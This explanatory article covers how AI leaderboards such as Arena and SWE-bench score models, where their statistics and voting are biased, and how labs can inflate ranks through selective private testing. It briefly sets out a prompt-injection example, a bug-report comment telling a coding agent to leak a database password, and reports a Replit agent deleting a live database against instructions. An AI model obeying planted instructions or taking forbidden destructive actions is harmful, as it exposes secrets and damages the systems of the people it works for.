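# AI leaderboards as early signals: what Arena rankings and coding benchmarks show about real-world performance and security

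## What AI leaderboards are and what people infer from them

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by one score. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions and write prose or computer code. Companies release new models every few weeks and disclose little about how they made them, so a leaderboard position is often the first public evidence about a new model that does not come directly from the company selling it.

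Leaderboards fall into two types, depending on who judges the answers. In one, people vote. The best-known site is Arena, earlier called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two models whose names are hidden, and picks the better one. Arena calls each comparison a battle and uses a statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, to turn millions of battles into one strength score for each AI model.

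In the other family of leaderboards, a program scores models on a benchmark, which is a fixed or regularly renewed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. SWE-bench is a widely used programming benchmark. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how it works. The model receives the code of an open-source project and the text of a bug report, and edits the code without seeing the tests. A program then runs tests that check the repair and older tests that check whether the edit broke anything else. The model gets credit only if all of them pass. The resolved rate is the share of tasks that earn credit.

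An Arena vote records a user's preference on a request the user chose, whereas a test result records whether an output met a condition set in advance. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese summary of Arena's tables, says that the votes reflect users' subjective preferences and do not test absolute ability. Arena wrote in January 2026 that its users' everyday tasks yield signals of real-world usefulness that no static benchmark can capture alone. Both could be right, because voters bring requests that no benchmark author would think of but may also vote for a confident answer that is wrong.

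### From HumanEval to Arena

Later coding benchmarks followed the design of HumanEval, which OpenAI published in 2021. It contains 164 short Python exercises, and a program checks each answer by running it. Each exercise involves writing a single function, which is very different from repairing a large codebase that other people wrote.

Chatbot Arena began in early 2023 as a research project at UC Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab, according to McKay, in *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. SWE-bench followed in October 2023 and took its tasks from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. By August 2024 the best agents, which are models that take actions over many steps with tools such as a file editor, solved 20% of the tasks. That month OpenAI and the benchmark's makers released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks, after professional developers had flagged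 many of the original tasks for vague descriptions or unfair tests.

Arena meanwhile grew into a business. LMSYS, the research collective behind it, gave it a separate website in September 2024 to support its independence (*Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). It became a company in spring 2025, when it had about a million visitors a month, and took the name Arena on 28 January 2026. Angelopoulos, the company's chief executive, reported in *$100M in eight months* that by June 2026 it had more than 10 million monthly visitors and 82 million votes. These are the company's own figures and cover all its boards, including those for images and video. The Text board, for everyday chat, had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models on 22 November 2026 (Arena, 2026).

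### Who acts on rankings

Arena addresses buyers directly. In November it listed prices beside scores on its Text board and recommended one model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, as offering near-frontier performance at a tenth of the price. The Next Web (2026) reported that Arena also sells detailed analyses of its users' judgements to AI labs and other companies. This service reached $30 million in annualised revenue by December 2025 and more than tripled that by June 2026.

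Whether companies then buy by rank is less clear. PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football* (August 2025) reported that bettors gave Claude, Anthropic's model, a 2% chance of topping Arena at the end of the year. It also cited a claim by Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, that Claude was the favourite of enterprise customers. Even if Menlo's claim is given less weight because of its investment, this hints that many firms were choosing models for reasons other than rank.

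In January 2026 the ranking company LMArena announced a $150 million funding round led by Felicis and UC Investments, the University of California's investment arm. The sum shows that investors expect demand for rankings, but it is much weaker evidence that they value an AI laboratory by where its models rank.

Laboratories cite leaderboard ranks when they launch models. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it pointed to the Arena score of an "experimental" version. Arena then said in a statement that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to suit human preferences (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena also added the publicly available version as a separate entry and tightened its rules.

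Kalshi and Polymarket, two prediction markets where people trade contracts on future events, settle their "best AI model" contracts by rank on Arena's Text board, without any further judgement. Raab (2025), in *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses*, put trading across such markets at around $20 million in August 2025. Small details in the rules can decide which traders are paid. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) gives the rules for December 2026. Kalshi reads the board at 10 a.m. on the last day of the month and Polymarket at noon. If two companies' unrounded scores are tied, Polymarket picks the winner by alphabetical order. In October 2026, Polymarket traders who had backed Google won, while every model listed on Kalshi lost, because Kalshi's contracts name single models and none of the listed ones came first. DeFi Rate promotes betting sites,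 but it takes these results from the venues' own data.

Governments' use of leaderboards is the hardest to document. The closest example comes from an Iranian news agency, Mehr News (2026), which used Arena's August tables to argue that Chinese laboratories now compete directly with American ones at the frontier. Such an analysis may shape what officials believe about national standing, but it does not show that any of them acted on it.

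OpenAI's use of SWE-bench is a clearer case of a benchmark informing decisions about risk. In 2024 the company used it as one of several tests under its Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities, to track whether its models could work autonomously. For this purpose, the worrying error is underestimating a model's ability, rather than the usual one of overestimating it. A faulty test that rejects correct answers makes a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

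### Three inferences from a rank

People tend to draw three conclusions from a high rank, often all at once: the model is better than those ranked below it, the best that any model can do has improved, and the model will do real work well and safely. Each conclusion requires more evidence than the one before it.

A leaderboard can show that one model is better than another only if the gap between their scores is larger than the margin of error. On the Text board of late November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1,527 points and its sibling Argon second with 1,520. ITHome gives the margins of error as 10 points for Carbon and 5 for Argon, so the two ranges overlap, and it treats gaps of this size as ties. Even a larger gap would only show which model did better on particular requests with particular judges. That same week, Carbon ranked fourth on Arena's board for web development,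 53 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) makes the general point that the ranking of agents can change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulties and the judge, so an agent may look better because it happens to suit the tasks in the sample.

Claims about the frontier compare scores over time, so the test has to stay the same, but SWE-bench has changed. The same OpenAI model, GPT-4o, solved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of those in SWE-bench Verified, using the best openly available harness in each case (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it on a task). Changing the harness can have an even larger effect. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset, GPT-4 scored 2.7% in an early harness and 28.3% in a later one. That gain was useful to anyone who wanted bugs fixed, but it did not come from a better model.

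Arena rankings alone do not show how much better newer models are. The top score on Arena's Text board rose from 1,508 on 21 August 2026 to 1,527 on 22 November, but Claude Opus 4.6, which had won the February betting on that board, was still seventh, 24 points behind the leader. The newer models may be hardly better at everyday chat, or they may be much better at things that voters seldom ask for or cannot judge.

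Concluding from a leaderboard that a model will do real work well requires evidence from outside the test that the tasks resemble the work, that the model succeeds consistently, and that its failures are minor. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, describe how an AI assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a live database despite being told not to. An average score doesn't show this risk, because it counts a misformatted answer and a deleted database each as one failed task.

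### Capability, reliability and robustness

Suppose a web shop's login page crashes whenever a password contains a quotation mark, and a developer gives the bug to an agent. Capability is whether the agent can fix it at all, which one success in a few attempts is enough to show. Reliability is whether the agent fixes it nearly every time the developer asks. Robustness is whether the agent still behaves well when the input is unusual or hostile. For example, an attacker might add a comment to the bug report telling the agent to copy the shop's database password into a public file. A robust agent would ignore the comment and still fix the login page.

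An average success rate combines capability and reliability in one number. Rabanser and colleagues separate them with a measure of consistency. They run each task several times, take the share *p* of runs that succeed, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. A task contributes 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. Suppose two agents both score 50% on a benchmark, but one solves the same half of the tasks on every run, for a consistency of 1, while the other has an even chance on every task, for a consistency of 0. A leaderboard would show them as tied, although a developer could work comfortably with the consistent agent once she had learned which tasks to do herself.

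Even an agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts will successfully complete ten jobs in a row only about 35% of the time, assuming each attempt is independent (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that, over two years of releases, accuracy climbed but reliability improved only slightly. Two benchmarks are a narrow base, and the tests predate the Gemini 4 models now at the top of Arena, so the gap between accuracy and reliability gains may have changed. Their overall score gives equal weight to consistency, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and robustness, and other weights could change the findings. They deliberately left safety out of that average, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still score well.

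Their "robustness" also covers only ordinary problems: tools that time out, reordered data fields, and reworded instructions. They exclude deliberate attacks, so an agent could do well on all their measures and still obey the comment in the bug report.

### Construct validity and Goodhart's law

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the concept because nobody can observe traits such as personality directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI by splitting a benchmark into the phenomenon of interest, the task that stands in for it and the metric that scores the task. For SWE-bench, the phenomenon is skill at solving real software problems, the task is to repair old bugs in 12 Python projects, and the metric is whether the tests pass. A model could score well but still fall short in that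 skill, for example by writing repairs that pass the tests but that no maintainer would accept.

The same scheme fits Arena, where the phenomenon is usefulness, the task is whatever visitors type, and the metric is their vote. Arena's weakness is instead in the metric. Visitors make real requests, but they can prefer an answer that doesn't serve them well.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About half (53.4%) offered evidence that they measured what they were meant to measure. The review covers papers only through 2024, and reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately, so the percentages are rough. Still, readers have little reason to assume that anyone has checked whether an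 unfamiliar benchmark is valid.

A leaderboard can also become less valid over time because, as Goodhart's law holds, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. When nobody is chasing votes, a model that wins many of them is probably helpful, since helpfulness is the main way to win them. Once a high rank brings customers, headlines and betting payouts, a laboratory has reason to look for whatever else wins votes and train for that. Meta's experimental Llama 4 entry fits this pattern. Its score may have accurately recorded what voters liked, but it was a poor guide to the model that people could download.

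## How votes become an Arena score

A visitor to Arena might ask how to get red wine out of a carpet, then vote for one of two anonymous answers or call a tie. The Text leaderboard is based on more than nine million such votes. How much a vote affects the scores depends on which two models were compared, whether the vote passes Arena's filters, and the statistical method used to calculate the scores.

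### From a prompt to a usable vote

Under Arena's testing policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), public models usually have an equal chance of appearing in a battle, but Arena can show new and leading models more often. Every battle includes at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles include only public models. The rest can include unreleased models, which developers can test anonymously.

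Arena then discards some votes, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes the main filters. Arena limits how many battles it keeps for each prompt in the most frequent 0.5%, so that a common greeting or a famous riddle doesn't dominate the score. This removes about 10% of votes. Another filter uses a language model to find and remove votes on prompts such as "What is your name?", because a voter who learns which company's model wrote an answer may vote for the brand. These make up fewer than 4% of votes. Since September 2025, Arena has also removed votes from people whose voting patterns look statistically anomalous. This helps against careless voting, but deliberate manipulation is harder to catch.

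A model joins the board once its rating has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more. If some of those votes came from anonymous testing before release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which gives a model a provisional automatic rating while human votes accumulate. Automatic judging can bring its own bias. Arena reported in September that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do.

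### From votes to a score

A plain win percentage would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The Bradley-Terry model deals with this by giving each AI model a strength, β, and assuming that the chance of a win depends only on the difference between the two strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B)))

Equal strengths give each side a 50% chance. Nobody can observe β directly, so Arena estimates it by maximum likelihood. For any set of candidate strengths, the formula assigns a probability to every vote that people actually cast. A computer searches for the strengths that make the whole collection of votes most probable, by maximising

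Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

The sum runs over all battles, p is the predicted chance that A wins, and y is 1 if A won and 0 if B won. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil describe this as logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

If A wins 60 of 100 battles against B, the best fit gives A odds of 1.5 to 1. If B also wins 60 of 100 against C, the statistical model multiplies the odds (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25) and predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time, even if the two have never been compared. Arena can therefore rank more than 400 models without testing every pair.

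When the votes contradict that logic, the fit can only approximate them, because a single score cannot represent a model that is strong against some opponents and weak against others. Suppose A and C do meet 100 times and each wins 50, perhaps because C is good at the requests A handles badly. No set of strengths can reproduce all three results. The best fit gives A a 53% chance against B and 57% against C, neither of which matches the votes.

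Arena then converts the strengths to a scale that resembles chess ratings. Multiplying β by 400/ln(10) and adding a constant gives a rating R, and the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Angelopoulos and colleagues call the conversion cosmetic because it leaves every prediction unchanged. Only the gaps between ratings are meaningful. A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 that the higher-rated model wins.

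The gaps at the top of the Text board are much smaller than that. In the week of 16–22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon (1,527) led Gemini 4 Argon (1,520) by 7 points. Dividing that gap by 400 gives 0.0175, and 1/(1 + 10^(−0.0175)) is 0.510, so Carbon should win 51.0% of its battles against Argon. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 22nd that week with 1,488 points, according to ITHome. Carbon's expected win rate against it is 55.6%, so about 44 of every 100 votes would still go to the model ranked 21 places lower.

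These percentages count a tie as half a win for each side, which is the usual way to include ties in such a fit. Ties are common, so a version of the board that excludes them has roughly a quarter fewer votes per model. Its top two scores are 1,550 and 1,547, compared with 1,526 and 1,522 when ties count, and the leader's advantage over Claude Fable 5 grows from 22 points to 27. Part of the apparent difference in strength therefore depends on how Arena treats ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, a 2025 conference paper, found that modelling ties separately fits Arena's votes significantly better.

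Outsiders can check much of this arithmetic because LMArena published the code that produces its leaderboards in December 2025 and releases a fraction of its votes. They cannot recompute the full leaderboard without the rest of the votes.

### Which ranks are really ties

Another group of visitors would have produced slightly different scores, so each score has a 95% confidence interval, shown as a ± figure beside it. For a model with n votes against evenly matched opponents and no ties, the margin is roughly 680/√n points. This follows from the usual margin of error for a percentage, since each percentage point of win rate near 50% corresponds to about 7 rating points.

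The published margins come close to this estimate. Carbon's margin was 10 points on 4,262 votes, as the formula predicts. In the category for conversations with several turns, the leader scored 1,564 with a margin of 25 points on 605 votes, where the formula predicts 28. At the 1,000-vote minimum, the margin would be about 21 points either way, a range wider than the gap between first and tenth place in November. Separating two models 7 points apart, like Carbon and Argon, would take about 19,000 votes for each.

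Arena also publishes a rank spread, the range of places a model could occupy given all the models' margins of error. By Arena's definition, a model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit exceeds the model's own lower limit. The following figures come from the Text board that Arena published on 18 November.

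| Model | Score | Votes | Rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1 | 1–3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 2 | 1–3 |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1,511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 3 | 1–8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,503 ± 3 | 84,375 | 6 | 3–11 |
| Kimi K3 | 1,487 ± 4 | 41,402 | 20 | 11–32 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1,485 ± 10 | 3,995 | 24 | 9–50 |

The two Kimi models are only 2 points apart, but the newer one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has a tenth as many votes, and its rank could be anywhere from 9th to 50th. Its listed rank of 24th is much too uncertain for a buyer to treat as fact.

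Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which can hide real differences. Carbon could rank as low as third and Claude Opus 4.6 as high as third, so they count as tied, even though Carbon's lowest plausible score, 1,516, is 10 points above the highest for Opus 4.6. Comparing the score intervals directly works better, but it can also miss a real difference. The intervals for Argon and Muse Wonder meet at 1,517, but their scores differ by 11 points, which is more than their combined margin of about 8 points (√(5² + 6²)) if the errors are independent.

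### Uneven votes and rival rating systems

Claude Opus 4.6 has about 20 times as many votes as Carbon. Since July 2025 Arena has corrected for such imbalances by giving less weight to frequent pairings and more to rare ones. Without this correction, if Arena paired model A with B much more often than with C in the earlier example of contradictory results, the fit would depend mostly on the A–B results, and A's score would rise without any change in its answers. Arena says that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however it chooses the pairs. Reweighting also widens the intervals, because some votes now have a large influence on the result.

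In *Ranking Unraveled* (2024), University of Michigan researchers asked whether Arena should use Bradley-Terry and compared it with three other rating systems. One was Elo, the chess system that Arena used until December 2023. Elo updates both ratings after every game. The winner gains K × (1 − E) points, where E is its expected chance of winning and K is a number the organiser chooses. A win between equally rated players is worth 16 points if K is 32 and 2 points if K is 4. The order of the games also affects the final ratings, which makes sense for a chess player who improves over a career but not for an AI model that stays the same between releases.

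Glicko, which is common in e-sports, extends Elo by tracking how uncertain each rating is. A surprising result changes an uncertain rating a lot and a well-established one only a little. The fourth system used Markov chains, the mathematics behind Google's ranking of web pages. It treats the ranking as a random walk from model to model that tends to move towards winners. The model where the walk spends the most time ranks highest.

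Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* summarises the tests. The researchers ranked models using part of two collections of votes, one from Chatbot Arena and one of their own, and checked how well the rankings matched win rates in the remaining votes. They also looked at how much each ranking system depended on its settings, and whether its rankings were consistent with chains of results (if A beats B and B beats C, A should rank above C). Glicko tended to give the most consistent rankings, especially when some models had far more comparisons than others. Bradley-Terry could be accurate when models had similar numbers of comparisons, but otherwise it could make a new model look too strong. Rankings from Elo and the Markov chains changed a great deal with the settings used.

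The study predates Arena's reweighting, so it doesn't show that Glicko would beat the current method. The study's warning about new models still seems right. When hundreds of uncertain scores are ranked, those that are high partly by luck tend to end up near the top. Carbon led the November board with fewer votes than any other model in the top 10. Its wide margin of error reflects that uncertainty, but a headline or betting contract that uses only the rank ignores it.

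### Style control and position

More votes can shrink random error, but they cannot remove a preference that most voters share. Many voters seem to like long answers with headings, bold text and lists. In August 2024 LMSYS introduced style control, which estimates the effect of these features and subtracts it. The method adds four terms to the regression:

ln(odds that A wins) = β_A − β_B + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × headings + γ₃ × bold + γ₄ × lists

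Each feature enters as the difference between the two answers, and the computer estimates the γ values together with the strengths. If longer answers win more often across models, γ₁ is positive, and the calculation attributes part of those wins to length. A model that usually writes long answers then loses the points it gained from length. Its adjusted score estimates how it would do against an opponent whose answers matched its own on these features.

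The scores quoted above already include this correction. Comparing the November board with a 27 October version, for which Arena had switched style control off, shows its effect. With style control on, one OpenAI model rose from 43rd to 23rd, while a Mistral model fell from 99th to 145th and a Xiaomi model from 11th to 31st. New models added in the three weeks between the two boards explain some of this movement, but they can't explain most of it. The Xiaomi model had almost the same number of votes on both dates, yet its score was 11 points lower with style control on.

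The correction assumes that style has the same effects throughout a board. In August 2025 Arena switched the correction off for its Search board after noticing that style worked differently there. A more basic objection is that formatting can be part of a good answer. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and a longer answer may cover something the shorter one left out. Style control subtracts the credit for those improvements too.

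Arena found two further biases in a new kind of battle. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of its one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, and on 12 May it began counting the votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same developer as the model that had written the earlier replies. Perhaps people who choose to chat with a Claude model, for example, already like its style, or perhaps another Claude model continues the conversation more smoothly.

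Arena corrected both biases the way it had corrected for style, by adding terms to the regression. One term captures the advantage of appearing on the left in these battles, and the other marks whether a model has the same developer as the model used in the earlier conversation. Arena did not report the size of either effect in its announcement. Results from a French arena show that such biases are not universal.

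### What 137,000 French votes show about formatting

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) examines compar:IA, a similar arena run by the French government. Zilinskas works for the platform. The researchers took 137,293 votes on French conversations in which the user chose a winner, and reconstructed the text visible when the user voted. They found no advantage for the model on the left, which won 49.94% of the time.

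They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model with extra terms for formatting, length and language. The table below shows how much an answer's odds of winning rise when it has more of a feature than the other answer by one standard deviation, roughly a typical difference. The last column is based on the 127,092 votes that had every measurement.

| Feature | On its own | With other formatting | With length and language too |
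|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |

A 19% rise in the odds turns an even chance into 54%. On Arena's scale, that equals about 30 points, more than the gap between first and tenth place in November, although the two sites have different voters. The figures shrink from left to right because long answers also tend to contain bold text and lists, so each feature looks more important when the others are left out. It is therefore risky to say how much any one of them matters. Extra length went with 45% higher odds among shorter answers but only 6% among longer ones, a difference the average doesn't show. In the full model, varied vocabulary, which a reader notices only by reading, had a larger association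 (+16.8%) than bold text.

Bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange, but only 7% higher odds when they voted after several. People may rely on appearance until they have seen more of what a model can do. But users chose whether to continue the conversation, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

Adjusting for formatting moved Mistral Large from 3rd place to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. Adjusting for length and language as well moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. In July, style control moved GPT-5.3 even further, from 47th to 1st, in the site's own live ranking, which used different data.

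If formatting merely misled voters, removing its effect should bring the ranking closer to results on tests without human voters. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this against the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, using the 38 models that appeared in both. The correlation with the index was 0.72 for the raw ranking (1 would be perfect agreement), 0.70 for the formatting-adjusted ranking, and 0.64 for the fully adjusted one. These differences could easily be chance, but they give no evidence that adjustment makes the ranking more accurate.

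The comparison has an important weakness because it omits GPT-5.3 and some of the other models that moved furthest. Benchmarks also have flaws. To settle the question, an arena would have to show voters the same content with and without formatting, at random. Until someone does that, the paper's recommendation to publish both rankings is sensible, because a model that ranks high on both is a safer choice than one that needs a particular correction to rank high.

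### Checking the facts

Formatting's effect on votes matters most if it helps a wrong answer win. In July 2026 Arena began measuring errors directly, with an optional ranking that combines votes and factual accuracy. Arena takes a random sample of battles and extracts the claims in each answer that a web search could verify. AI search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a bigger difference counts as a stronger win.

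In Arena's fact checks, an answer with no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are largely true and beats one whose claims are largely false. A model could therefore do well on the fact checks alone by never saying anything definite. To prevent this, Arena gives the fact checks a weight of 25% and the votes 75%, since voters penalize empty answers.

By launch, Arena had labelled more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 Text battles, and about 87% of those claims were true. Answers averaged five claims. If errors were spread evenly and independently, only about half of five-claim answers would contain no false claims (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). Errors probably cluster in bad answers, so the real share without false claims is likely higher. Arena also warns in *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) that its checking is more pedantic than most people would be. Even so,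 factual errors are common enough to matter when a few points decide the ranking.

Votes and factual accuracy were only weakly related. As the weight on facts increased, OpenAI's and SpaceXAI's models rose or held steady, while Anthropic's and Google's fell or held steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 dropped sharply. Google and Anthropic held nine of the top ten places on the Text board in November, so a reader who cares about accuracy has good reason to turn on the factual ranking, which is off by default.

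This measure also has limits. The AI agents that check claims may share the misconceptions of the models they check. They also look only at claims that can be confirmed on the web, which excludes, for example, a model's claim that it ran a program's tests and they all passed.

### What the corrections leave in

Suppose a visitor asks whether two medicines are safe to take together and gets two answers with the same length and layout, one of them dangerously wrong. The visitor probably can't tell which one is wrong. If people in this position guess, their votes pull all the models' scores closer together. A model that wins 60% of battles among voters who can judge would win only 55% if half of its voters guessed, and its lead would shrink from 70 points to 35. Collecting more votes would narrow the margin of error around 35 but would not restore the lead to 70.

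Voters who guess don't favour either model, but if enough voters reward agreement, the more agreeable model gains points. For example, someone who has misjudged a business plan may prefer the model that praises it to the one that finds the gap in its budget. Style control cannot correct for this if the two answers look the same. The fact checks may not help either, because the plan's weakness depends on a judgement about one person's circumstances, which nobody can look up.

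The mix of prompts also limits what the overall score can show. Arena classes only 5.5% of its prompts as expert-level. If a new model were 100 points stronger than another on those prompts and no better on the rest, its overall score would be only about 5 or 6 points higher, a difference too small to notice for most models on the board. The Expert board, which Arena added in November 2025, and the boards for particular occupations are therefore more useful for choosing a model for specialist work. The mix also changes over time. The battles that Arena began counting in May contain more coding and more long, difficult requests than earlier ones, so the overall score now reflects somewhat different skills.

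The voters also don't represent everyone who uses AI. Arena counts more than 700 million conversations but 82 million votes. Arena didn't ask for a vote in many of those conversations, but the scores still reflect the people who chose to vote.

Despite these faults, votes have advantages that a fixed test can't easily match. New prompts arrive every day, so a developer cannot train a model on next week's questions. The voter usually wrote the prompt and knows what they wanted from it. Votes can also judge answers to the many ordinary requests that have no correct answer for a program to check, such as a request for a kinder way to word an email.

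The French study also offers some evidence that votes measure more than local taste. Its raw ranking correlated at 0.79 with Arena's across 49 models, even though the two sites have different users and compar:IA's votes came from French conversations. Together with the 0.72 correlation with benchmark results, this suggests that voters detect real differences in capability. But because those models range from weak to excellent, the correlations support trusting Arena to tell a strong model from a mediocre one and provide very little evidence that it ranks the top five in the right order.

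## Private testing, selective release and vote manipulation

Arena scores are calculated on the assumption that every model enters on the same terms and that people vote for the answer they prefer. In 2025, researchers reported that some companies were testing many unreleased versions of a model on the site and publishing the score of only one. Other researchers have since calculated how much dishonest votes, or even honest votes on carefully chosen prompts, could raise a model's rank.

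### Why the best of many tests looks too good

If a laboratory privately tests 27 equally good versions of a model, their scores will still differ by chance. Suppose each score has a standard error of 5 points (a 95% margin of about 10, like Gemini 4 Carbon's in November). The highest of 27 random draws from a bell curve is on average 2.0 standard errors above the centre, so the top-scoring version will on average look about 10 points better than it is. That is more than the 7-point gap between first and second place on the Text board that month.

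This selection bias grows slowly with the number of versions, from about 0.6 standard errors for two versions to 1.5 for ten and 2.2 for fifty. It shrinks as votes accumulate, because more votes reduce the standard error.

Votes cast after release reduce the bias, because the luck that helped one version come out on top in testing doesn't carry over to new votes. If the winning version collected 4,000 votes in testing and Arena pools old and new votes, the expected error falls from 10 points to 5 after 4,000 new votes, and to 1 after 36,000. If Arena counted only the new votes, the bias would disappear immediately, but the margin of error would be wide again until enough votes came in.

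However, real versions are rarely equal. If the true strengths of the 27 versions had a standard deviation of 20 points, the top scorer would look about 41 points better than the average version. About 39 of those points would reflect a real difference in strength, so they would persist in fresh votes. Whether that is a problem depends on why the version is stronger. A version that reasons better deserves its place, but one whose tone happens to suit Arena's visitors will also keep its high score for as long as similar visitors vote. A rival developer that entered only one version had no chance to learn which tone they liked.

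### The evidence on private testing

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues tried to measure how much Arena's practices favoured large companies. The team included researchers from Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and had learned of private testing through its own submissions. They combined leaderboard records from January 2024 to April 2025, battles collected from the site in early 2025, votes Arena had published, and about 197,000 conversations from battles involving their own models.

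"The Leaderboard Illusion" attributes 27 anonymous models on the main board to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on the board for images. Reka, a small start-up, had one, and academic laboratories had none. These counts are estimates, because the researchers had to infer which company was behind each model. The data also cover only January to March 2025, when Meta was preparing the Llama 4 release, so they may undercount companies that released fewer models in those months. The version published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, keeps the figure of 27 but no longer names Meta in its abstract.

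The team entered its own models to test how much choosing between versions could raise a score. Two identical copies of one small model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The 17-point gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise, because each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. The 38-point gap between the different versions is a little over twice its standard error, so it probably reflects some real difference. Two pairs are too few to say how much a typical company gains by choosing between versions.

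#### Unequal shares of battles and data

Arena also showed some companies' models far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with at most 3.3% for a Reka model. More battles narrow a model's margin of error and can give its developer more data, because a developer that serves its own model can record every prompt Arena sends to it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. Together, 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had received 29.7%.

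Testing private versions of a model gives a company more prompts. When the team went from testing one version of its model to testing three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

One month's prompts help a developer prepare for the next month's because people repeat themselves. Of the prompts the team received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or about 9% if near-copies are included. New prompts still make up most of the test, and Arena limits how often the most common prompts count. But a developer with a large sample can learn what kinds of questions to expect, even if it cannot know the exact questions.

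The team tested the value of this data by training three versions of a small language model. All three had the same length of training, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the material. An AI judge then compared each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena.

| Arena share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
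|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly, so the training improved answers to Arena-like prompts without making the model more knowledgeable. The experiment is good evidence that a model can specialise in Arena's prompts, but weaker evidence of how much the leading laboratories gain from Arena data. A company with a popular chatbot already has plenty of conversations with ordinary users, so it would probably gain less from Arena's.

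#### Models that quietly disappeared

Arena had officially retired 47 models. The researchers found another 205 that had almost stopped appearing in battles without any announcement. In total, about 88% of open-weight models had been removed in one of these ways, compared with 80% of proprietary ones. The difference is modest, and Arena cannot keep showing every old model, but removing models makes the rankings statistically less reliable even when it affects both groups equally.

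A retired model's score is based on the prompts people typed while it was active. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. A retired model that was unusually good at Russian would not benefit from this shift, and its old results would still influence the scores of the models it was compared with. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through completely changed the final order. The researchers chose the win rates in that simulation, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how badly it affected the real leaderboard.

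### Arena's reply

Arena's *Our response* disputes most of these findings, and Arena had a good case on several numbers. An early draft put open models' share of the leaderboard at 8.8%. Arena replied that the calculation had left out open-weight models such as Llama, and that the true figure was 40.9%. The researchers' later conference slides put proprietary companies' share of the data at 61.4%, which leaves 38.6% for everyone else. The two sides now roughly agree on the number but still disagree about whether the division is fair.

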